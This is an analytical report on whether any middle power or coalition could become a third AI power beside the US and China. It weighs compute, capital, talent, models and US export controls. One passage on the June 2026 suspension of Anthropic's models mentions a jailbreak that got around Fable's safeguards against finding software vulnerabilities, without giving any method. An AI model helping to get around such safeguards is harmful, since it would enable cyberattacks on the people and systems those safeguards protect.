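# Could there be a third AI power besides the United States and China?

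## What would count as a third AI power

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and hold most of the hardware such models run on. Other countries mostly buy, rent or download what these two produce. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write that the governments of these other countries have to govern foreign companies' models, which they can neither license nor tax.

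Many of these governments say they want another option, usually called "sovereign AI". Strictly, the term means AI that a state can develop, run or control without another state's permission, but governments also use it for much weaker things. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends sovereign AI strategies to middle powers, but by this it means giving a country more influence over the AI it uses, and it treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable. A third AI power would need much more than this kind of influence. It would be a separate centre of AI power that the United States and China had to take into account. Scholars of international relations call such a centre a pole, and they have argued for decades about what qualifies a state as one.

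### Some terms

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of the chips. Chips differ a lot in performance, so analysts usually convert them into H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would give the same performance. The H100 is a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. A country may have enough compute to train one good model but not enough to run it for its whole population.

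A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines under a licence. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Lind (2024), a political scientist who has compared great powers since 1820, recounts how Russia had the dominant army in Europe at the start of the nineteenth century. Britain then industrialised, Russia fell behind technologically, and Britain and its allies beat it in the Crimean War. Timing matters for a third AI power because other countries may have already settled the ranking of powers if it emerges after such a shift.

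Scholars of international relations don't agree on what "middle power" means, but writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, uses it for advanced economies with a niche or some leverage of their own, and offers the G20 without China and the United States as a shorthand. Schwab and colleagues sort countries by whether they host a frontier developer, using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outside estimates up to July 2026 put both Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below this threshold. This report combines the two definitions and uses "middle power" to mean an economically advanced or large country, other than the United States and China, with no developer at the AI frontier.

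California's threshold is useful to lawyers, but it is a lenient test of AI power. It is fixed while the leaders keep advancing, so a French company could cross it next year and France would still be far from being a third AI power.

### Poles and great powers

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) set the terms of the modern debate, classed states as great powers by their combined capabilities, so one outstanding strength was not enough. He counted five or more great powers at any time before 1945 and two afterwards, the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain and France no longer qualified, although both went on to have nuclear weapons and worldwide interests.

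Randall Schweller divided great powers into poles and lesser great powers, because he thought that three states outranked the rest in the 1930s. *Realpolitik e teoria da tripolaridade* (Matos, 2022) quotes the rule from Schweller's 1998 book *Deadly Imbalances* that a pole must have more than "half the military capability of the most powerful state in the system". By that rule, Germany became a pole in 1935, alongside the United States and the Soviet Union. Britain, France, Italy and Japan were lesser great powers, and none could hold off a pole without joining a coalition.

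The threshold of one half is not very solid as a law of history. Lind took the states that historians already accept as great powers between 1820 and 1990 and calculated each one's gross domestic product (GDP) as a share of the leading state's, decade by decade. The median was 27 percent, and the middle half of the results ran from 17 to 45 percent. The Soviet Union had about 44 percent of American GDP at its peak, and it sustained a rivalry that absorbed American diplomacy and defence for decades. An essay on the Cato Institute's website also argues that great powers have never been quantitative peers, but that they all had enough weight to enter the others' calculations in peacetime and to do well against them in war.

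Schweller was measuring something else, so these figures do not refute him. His index combined industrial production, population and military strength, and it put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in 1935 and 1938. But the difference shows how much a country's rank depends on the index. In *Reconsiderations*, a review of Schweller's book, Peter T. (2016) complains that the index ranks Britain well behind Germany in the 1930s, although Britain had command of the sea, the world's second financial centre and the resources of an empire. Germany had the stronger army and air force. Peter T. doubts that anyone can add up such different strengths into one number for each country and compare the two. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, goes further and reads Schweller's own figures for 1940 as showing several leading powers, including France, where Schweller saw three.

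Lind finds a related fault in the best-known index of this family, the Composite Index of National Capability, which measures bulk but not sophistication. In 2007 it ranked India third in the world, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain, and it shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as Soviet industry was falling behind the technological frontier. A count of chips could mislead in the same way if it treated old processors as equal to new ones.

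### The capability test

A candidate passes the capability test if its AI resources and models are a large enough fraction of those of the existing powers. "Large enough" can reasonably mean two things.

One definition borrows Schweller's threshold for the 1930s, under which a third AI power would need at least half of what the leader has. Nothing about that period makes half the right fraction for AI, and judging by Lind's record, the threshold is strict. But it fits the ordinary meaning of a pole as a state in the top class, and it is hard to meet by manipulating the figures.

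The other reading requires parity with China, the weaker of the two. Hardly anyone doubts that China counts. Lind concludes that the world has two great powers, and Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, also sees a system forming around the United States and China. If China is an AI power with the compute and models it has, a newcomer with as much ought to be one too. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has 100 units of compute and China has 20. The half-of-the-leader reading would then require 50 units, which would exclude China itself, while parity with China would require 20. A test that excludes one of the two acknowledged powers is probably measuring the wrong thing, so I would put more weight on parity with China, and a candidate that falls short of it has no good claim to be a third AI power.

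Either way the target moves. A candidate that doubles its compute while the leaders triple theirs has lost ground.

The fraction also depends on which kind of power is counted. Motin distinguishes power that a state can use now from latent power, the people and wealth from which it could build more. In AI, savings, electricity and engineers are latent power, while chips in working data centres and models that people use are power a state can use now. States differ in how much effort they put into turning the first kind into the second. Japan before the Second World War had a GDP per head at or below the bottom of Lind's normal range for great powers, yet it fielded a great power's forces. The size of a candidate's economy therefore doesn't settle whether it qualifies. For models, a percentage means little, so the more natural measure is how many months the candidate's best model lags behind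 the leaders' best.

### The independence test

A country could pass the capability test and still not be a third AI power. If a foreign government can cut off its chip supply or have its machines shut down, that government holds the power, however many chips the country has. To pass the independence test, a country must be able to keep building and running its AI even if Washington or Beijing tries to stop it.

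Self-reliance has long been part of what scholars mean by a great power. Lind quotes Jack Levy, who expected great powers to have "relative self-sufficiency" in security, and Nuno Monteiro, who expected them to be able to fight unaided in a distant region. Motin thinks India is closer to being a great power than any other country that isn't one, and denies it that status mainly because it depends on foreign weapons, technology and natural resources.

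Levy's word "relative" is worth keeping because no country makes everything that AI needs. If the test required that, no country would count as an AI power. China, for example, has continued to train competitive models even though American export controls have hurt it. These controls require firms to get a government licence before selling certain technologies abroad.

Who could switch a candidate off, then, and where? The answer differs by layer.

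- Chips. A supplier state can refuse export licences. Chips already in place go on working, so the damage builds up slowly, as they age and rivals install newer ones.
- Data centres. A building on home soil does not help much if a foreign company owns the machines and operates them, because that company has to obey the law of its own country. Here a cut-off could take days.
- Models. A developer that sells access over the internet can end it at once. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, though its maker can decline to release the next one.
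- Coding tools. These are AI systems that write and test software, including the software of AI research itself. A laboratory that relies on a foreign one would keep its chips and its models if it lost access, and would work more slowly than its rivals.

Leicht argues that every strategy open to the middle powers needs compute, model weights and access to advanced systems, and that they control none of these, so what they get depends on other countries' foreign and trade policy. That seems right to me in general, but it is too broad to settle individual cases. A country that runs an open-weight model on chips it owns is in a much safer position than one that rents both, even if neither could replace its chips.

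A country's dependence on others is also hard to measure in advance, just as states, Peter T. remarks, often misjudge their relative power until a war reveals it. Contracts and licences show who could formally cut a country off. How well the country would cope, and whether the supplier would accept the harm to its own firms, remains partly a guess until somebody tries.

### Ally, host, chokepoint

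Countries can be very important in AI without being poles, and much of the discussion of a third power is about one of three lesser roles.

A valued ally has good access inside one camp. Leicht compares this to the Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence with the United States, and to the NATO allies that receive nuclear technology under tight safeguards. Britain is an example in AI because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and so learns early what they can do. Such access is valuable, but an ally has it only by invitation.

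A host provides land, electricity and often money for data centres that mainly serve others. The United Arab Emirates has one under construction in Abu Dhabi as part of Stargate, a data-centre programme led by the American company OpenAI. Hosting can bring a country income and a chance to be heard by the US government, but the owner of the chips and models mostly decides what runs in the data centre.

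The holder of a chokepoint controls a step in the supply chain that others cannot soon replace. The standard example is the Netherlands, where ASML is the only firm that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Of the three roles, this one comes closest to independent power. It lets a country deny things to others, but it does not give the country a frontier model.

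Chatham House gives middle powers similar advice. It sets out four routes: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. Becoming a superpower is not one of the four, and only sharing sovereignty could plausibly lead to that.

How much a country gains from a lesser role, such as ally or host, depends on what the two leaders decide. Leicht describes one world in which they restrict access to their best models and a middle power needs a patron, and another in which they sell freely and any country with a decent source of revenue can buy what it needs. Being a pole is attractive because the country would depend less on which of these worlds comes about.

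### The candidates

Lind's figures suggest Japan, Germany and India as candidates. Japan and Germany have economies on the scale of past great powers, and India is close to that level. Lind does not count them as great powers because their military strength or spending falls short, but that matters less in a contest over data centres and models. Motin counts Russia as a third great power today because of its army, arms industry and nuclear arsenal. Those are not what a country needs to train AI models, and Russia is not a serious candidate for third AI power.

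The European Union is a candidate because it pools Germany's economy with those of 26 other states and has a developer, Mistral, that is not too far behind the frontier. Its weakness is that it remains an organisation of independent states without a single command, which is why Motin refuses to call it a pole. India has a large population, many engineers and a long history of avoiding alignment with either side. The Gulf states have few people, but they have capital, cheap energy and governments that can commit both quickly. Japan is best considered together with South Korea, because the two countries make many of the materials, machines and memory chips that everyone else's AI depends on.

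The remaining candidate is a coalition of such countries, perhaps including Britain and Canada. On paper, this is the easiest way to pass the capability test, because the members' chips, money and researchers are added together. But Peter T.'s complaint about summing unlike things applies here with some force. Chips spread across six countries, under separate governments and contracts, may never be used together to train a single model, even if the combined total is respectable.

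## How compute, capital, talent and leading models are divided today

The usual estimates give the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The US and Chinese figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which estimated them for March 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks compute and models, published similar shares for May 2025. Newer figures put China further behind.

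### Compute

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a joint frontier project from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) for October 2025. The counts come from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which are groups of AI chips wired together so they can work on one job.

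That list is far from complete. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world total, estimated from chip sales, had passed 15 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million. The three counts from October 2025 add up to 1.39 million, less than a tenth of either total.

China's share of the missing nine-tenths is probably larger than its share of the recorded tenth. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that China's share rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent in early 2022 and then fell, but leaves open whether this pattern was real or came from gaps in its coverage.

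In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate based on tracking chips rather than the buildings that house them. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so customs records show where most of them go next. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. Leaving out older chips hardly changes the shares, because world compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. These figures are a better starting point than 75 and 15 percent.

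According to figures republished in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips over the whole period but less than 10 percent of the compute, because many of its chips are less powerful.

That leaves about 18 percent for everyone else, nearly twice China's share. There is little evidence on individual countries' shares. ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India at 1.6 percent in a Hindi-language explainer but names no source. The EU's 5 percent figure dates from 2025, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes Europe will still have about 5 percent in 2031.

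China's total is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the customs-based shares missed all of these chips, China's share would be about four percentage points higher at the median and about nine points higher at the top of the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries, for a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, twelve times the count for October 2025.

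A companion article in ChinaTalk worked from demand and also reached 2.8 million, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the result depends on an assumed utilization rate. Its author estimated that Chinese AI work needs at least 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. He gives 10 to 30 percent as the common range, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The article claims only to be right within an order of magnitude, which seems fair.

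Some rankings also count planned data centres. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the United States at 39.7 million H100 equivalents, more than twice the current world total. It draws on Epoch AI's list of clusters, which labels planned sites as such, and seems to have included those sites in its figure. The list puts one planned phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100 equivalents for 2030, with a note that this is a very rough estimate based on the stated power capacity. Counting that phase as built would put the United Arab Emirates above the current world total.

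### Location, ownership and use

The shares above are based on where chips are located, which does not establish who owns them or who can use them. Location and ownership can differ widely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four positions on its territory, and Vietnamese companies hold one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither hosting a position nor being home to the company that holds it is enough to show that a government controls it.

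The middle powers own less AI compute than they host. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 11 percent, based on Epoch's ownership data and measured by electrical power. That leaves less than a fifth for all other owners, including American firms such as xAI and the smaller American cloud companies.

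American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to an Oxford University count reported by GZERO Media. Europe's share is less than 5 percent of the total. The count probably overstates China's position because it counts each hub once, whatever its size.

Many users of chips rent them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese firms get two-fifths of their AI compute from foreign data centres. In the same article, a former US official describes Southeast Asia as a hub for smuggled chips. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. So China uses part of the 18 percent that is counted as outside the two powers.

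A country's total compute also overstates what it could put into a single model. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories, and its *AI Chip Owners* notes that most of those laboratories do not own the chips they use.

### Capital

Estimates of American AI spending range from three to 23 times China's. Stanford's index, as cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), gives the highest ratio, with private AI investment in 2025 of nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money, so it understates China's spending. The gap is much smaller for AI infrastructure, where Abecassis and colleagues put expected spending in the same year at over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China.

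*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American firms named above will spend $764 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Not all of this is for AI, but it is probably the best guide to who will have the compute, and the ratio of 7.5 to one is close to the seven to one in Epoch's chip figures. China's firms also have less income from AI to pay for it. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

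No middle power is spending on this scale. Brookings thinks that even a programme limited to robotics and industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. The most plausible European and national funding instruments could provide only tens of billions. Brookings argues that Europe is rich enough to do more and that the obstacles to joint borrowing are political and legal. In Motin's terms, this wealth is latent power, and governments must agree to use it before it can pay for chips.

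### Talent

Talent looks like the middle powers' strongest asset. The most common evidence for this is a count by Abecassis and colleagues, who write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China. They conclude that a partnership of middle powers might "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers, or even a majority.

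According to a note in the paper, the 87 researchers are drawn from the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, in October 2025. The count includes anyone who works at an institution outside the United States and China, or who comes from a country outside them, wherever they work now. An Indian-born scientist who has spent thirty years in California therefore counts the same as a professor in Toronto. The paper does not give the number in each group, which a government would need to know if it wanted to hire them.

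A researcher's country of origin is a poor guide to whether they are available. Researchers who emigrated decades ago have families and colleagues where they live, and many moved partly because the compute was there. Some of the 87 may come from countries that no such partnership would include. The list also favors older work, because citations accumulate over a career, and it can miss engineers who keep training runs going on tens of thousands of chips but publish little.

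The count does support the weaker claim that a fairly small group of leading researchers may matter a great deal. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few of them. If so, a well-funded project might only have to persuade a few dozen to move, and some probably would for a high salary and work they believed in. But the middle powers would still have to recruit them.

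China and the United States also lead in AI talent, measured by where top researchers work. *The Economist* counted these researchers using papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found both countries well ahead of all others. MUFG, a bank, reproduces the count in its newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026).

A coalition would also need its researchers to work together, and the record of collaboration is not encouraging. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Large countries share many papers because they write many, so the researchers compared each pair of countries' joint papers with the number expected from their overall activity. In 2021, for instance, Italy wrote 198 papers with France, about 5 percent of Italy's international papers. Tunisia wrote only 52 with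 France, but these made up almost 15 percent of its international papers.

By this measure, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021, and China with 17. Britain, Germany, France and Italy had strong ties with smaller neighbours but not with one another. The candidates for a coalition have also moved in different directions since 2000. Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States, India and South Korea have moved closer to China and away from the United States, and France, Italy, Canada and Japan have moved closer to both.

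Gallo and colleagues suggest that India may be becoming a new pole of AI research, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that India is converging with China. Their collaboration data cover only published work and end in 2021, before the chatbot boom, so they are weak evidence of who could build a frontier model now.

### Models

American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight. Brookings takes these numbers from South Korea's science ministry, which cites Epoch AI's list. A notable model need not be a frontier model, and Brookings does not think the Korean ones match the best American and Chinese systems. In a chart by Poleg that weights the models in Epoch's database by training compute, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

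The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small on some measures. Heffernan cites ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two AI answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the American model Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. Heffernan gives the gap as 2.7 percent, but that percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Both countries have released stronger models since March 2026.

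The US lead over China is better measured in time. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts it at around 6.5 months. It reasons that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would normally be worth about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of this through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If that is right, China's position depends partly on access to American models. The lag also varies by task. An assessment by the American and British governments found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, was significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber operations.

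The gap for the rest of the world is harder to express in months, but even Mistral and Cohere appear to fall short of California's threshold.

### The capability test

The last column below gives China's figure as a percentage of the American one.

| Measure | United States | China | Others | China / US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, October 2025, in H100 equivalents (Abecassis and colleagues) | 1,079,000 | 231,000 | G7 without the US: 79,000 | 21% |
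| Share of AI compute supplied since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 14% |
| AI computing hubs by operator's nationality (GZERO Media) | 87 | 39 | Europe: 6 | 45% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Brookings) | $286bn | $12.4bn | – | 4% |
| Projected capital spending by large technology firms, 2026 (Heffernan) | $764bn | $102bn | – | 13% |
| Notable models, 2025 (Brookings) | 59 | 35 | South Korea: 8 | 59% |

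China's compute is 21 percent of the American total on the old counts and 14 percent on the new shares, well short of half. China reaches half the American level only on notable models, where a small model counts as much as a large one. This report therefore uses parity with China, rather than half of the leader's total, as the threshold for a third power. The ratio of Chinese to American compute is near the bottom of Lind's normal range for past great powers, though GDP and compute are only loosely comparable.

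The G7 without the United States falls short of that threshold as well. It has about 34 percent of China's compute by the older counts, and may have less if those counts miss more compute in China than elsewhere. All the countries outside the two powers would together pass the threshold on Epoch's newer shares, with 18 percent against China's 10 percent, but that total includes data centres that American companies own abroad and ones that Chinese firms rent. Single candidates are further from the threshold. The EU would have half of China's share if its 5 percent still holds, and India would have about a sixth.

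Matching China's compute would not be enough to become a third AI power. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but its models trail by only about half a year. The skill of its engineers is a large part of the reason, and distillation is a smaller part. A newcomer with as many chips but less skill would take longer to build models as good.

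## How Washington controls access to chips and models

Every candidate would have to buy most of the chips it needs to catch up with China, and most of the best chips on sale are American designs. The US government can interfere with these purchases at several points, including after delivery. It can also cut off access to American models, and in June 2026 it did so within hours.

### Why a bought chip stays under American rules

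Nvidia is an American firm, so American law applies to it directly, even when a European company orders its chips for a data centre in Germany. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can require a licence for such a sale and then refuse to grant it.

US export rules cover advanced chips made in Taiwan and shipped to Germany, even if the chips never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, and advanced chip factories use plenty of both. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised this rule in 2023. Since then, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms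 embargo, has needed a licence to receive controlled chips anywhere in the world.

The rules still apply to the chips after delivery. BIS can require a licence when the German owner resells them abroad or passes them to someone else in Germany. Since 19 November 2026 it has also counted some changes of use as transfers. If the data centre first serves German carmakers and later rents a large block of the same chips to a Chinese firm, the operator needs an American licence, even though the chips have not moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware.

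BIS may not have the legal power to go this far. The law firm WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Still, a foreign operator would be unwise to rely on winning that argument, because it will need new chips in a few years and BIS can stop those at the factory or the border.

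### From country quotas to control by customer

Before 2025, American chip licences mostly concerned China and the countries through which chips might reach it. The 2023 rules required licences for shipments to about 40 countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of approval to those not under an arms embargo. The list included all six Gulf monarchies but not India, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union.

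The Biden administration tried to replace this with a global system. In its last week it published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*, Japan and South Korea, in the top tier, were exempt from the restrictions. Mexico and Portugal, in the middle tier, faced new limits, and China and Russia, in the bottom tier, faced tighter versions of existing limits. Portugal's place in the middle tier would have been awkward for the European Union, because its members share a single market but would have had unequal access to chips.

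The limits for the middle tier included national quotas on computing power. Companies could still place small orders without a licence, up to somewhat more than 1,500 H100 equivalents. A quota would have legally capped the compute of a country that wanted to become an AI power, even if it could afford more. BIS also added a control on model weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, this covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold that California uses.

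American chip companies disliked the quotas. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA (2025)) complained to BIS that the licensing system covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster, although BIS had claimed to address only the most serious risks. The association speaks for firms that would have lost sales, but its complaint about breadth was fair, because a quota on everything a country buys is a blunt way to stop chips from reaching China.

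The quotas never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites harm to relations with dozens of countries placed in the second tier as one reason. The replacement it promised "in the future" came eighteen months later.

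Meanwhile, the administration negotiated with individual countries, notably Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which agreed to invest in the United States. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a planned global rule, Republic World (2026) reported, probably because officials disagreed about it. Two months later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the earlier Diffusion Rule. Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Exporters therefore had to weigh the risk of breaking a rule that the government had decided not to enforce but had not repealed.

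BIS finally repealed it with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until January 2027. The new rule sets no quotas and depends mainly on who will use the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will give companies from China or another embargoed country more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance", BIS's measure for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100 chips. That is less than 1 percent of the known clusters in the G7 outside the United States in October 2025. If the data centre won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

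BIS also now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these countries if their suppliers report to BIS every month, so an American cloud company can install chips in Malaysia without a licence while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS has set separate terms for the United Arab Emirates.

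Most of the candidates will find this easier to accept than quotas. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US has not banned data centres in allied countries from using American chips. A French or Japanese company that buys these chips for French or Japanese customers will usually need no licence.

But the new rule makes it hard for a country to stay neutral. A country that wanted to rent computing power to both American and Chinese customers would need Washington's permission to do so on American chips, beyond a small amount. BIS can also still add countries to the licence list and impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. The policy has changed direction twice in less than two years, so a government that plans to buy new chips every few years for a decade has little idea which rules will apply.

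When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, it also repealed the control on model weights. No general rule now governs foreign access to American models, but in June the government controlled that access without one.

### The cutoff of June 2026

Anthropic's most capable model at the time, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company first limited it to a group of partners, who were to use it to secure critical systems. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic then gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access that lasted less than two weeks. On 9 June Anthropic also released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the general public.

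On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

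The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep Fable from being used to find software vulnerabilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases by frontier developers.

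The government used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter named two AI models. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that it cited a section on emerging and foundational technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

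It is doubtful whether the law reaches this far. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the answers could be the export, but objects that Commerce imposed its licence requirement on the models and did not mention individual answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. This doubt made no practical difference to foreign users, because Anthropic complied the same evening.

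Americans regained access first, in late June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. By then, partner institutions abroad had been without Mythos for nearly three weeks. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban on Fable because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

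In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI, apparently without a formal order, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company, and elsewhere that it barred the public release, while Gold calls the government's action a request. The government later dropped this restriction too.

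### Two readings of the cutoff

Winter-Levy and his co-authors treat the episode as proof that much of the world relies on "the whims of the U.S. government" for frontier AI. They expect harsher restrictions if AI progress speeds up and the gap between the best models and the cheap alternatives widens, because the best models would then have greater military value and the United States would have more reason to keep them at home.

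On the other reading, the June restrictions arose from a domestic security dispute and affected foreigners only incidentally. The government was worried about a jailbreak, not about any ally, and it restored access in under three weeks. It had also clashed with Anthropic before. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist.

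The case for trusting American suppliers also rests on the fact that they and their customers depend on each other commercially. *Import Imperatives*, which Leicht wrote two months before the cutoff, distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: a supplier can raise its prices, ration computing power when it runs short, or cut the country off entirely. Leicht regards the last as a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its AI companies' business for a long time. He argues that building a complete national alternative in peacetime would bankrupt most countries before they needed it. He recommends contracts with several suppliers, some secure computing capacity at home for national security, and a weaker model from a trusted ally as a fallback. Mistral could provide that fallback for Europe.

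Washington's motives were probably domestic, but that is less reassuring for allies than it seems. OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month, which is hard to explain by a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The stated reason is also likely to persist, because people will find jailbreaks in future models too, and these will be more alarming as models become more capable. A government acting on domestic fears can cut off allies even when it has no complaint against them, which leaves them with no concession to offer in return for access.

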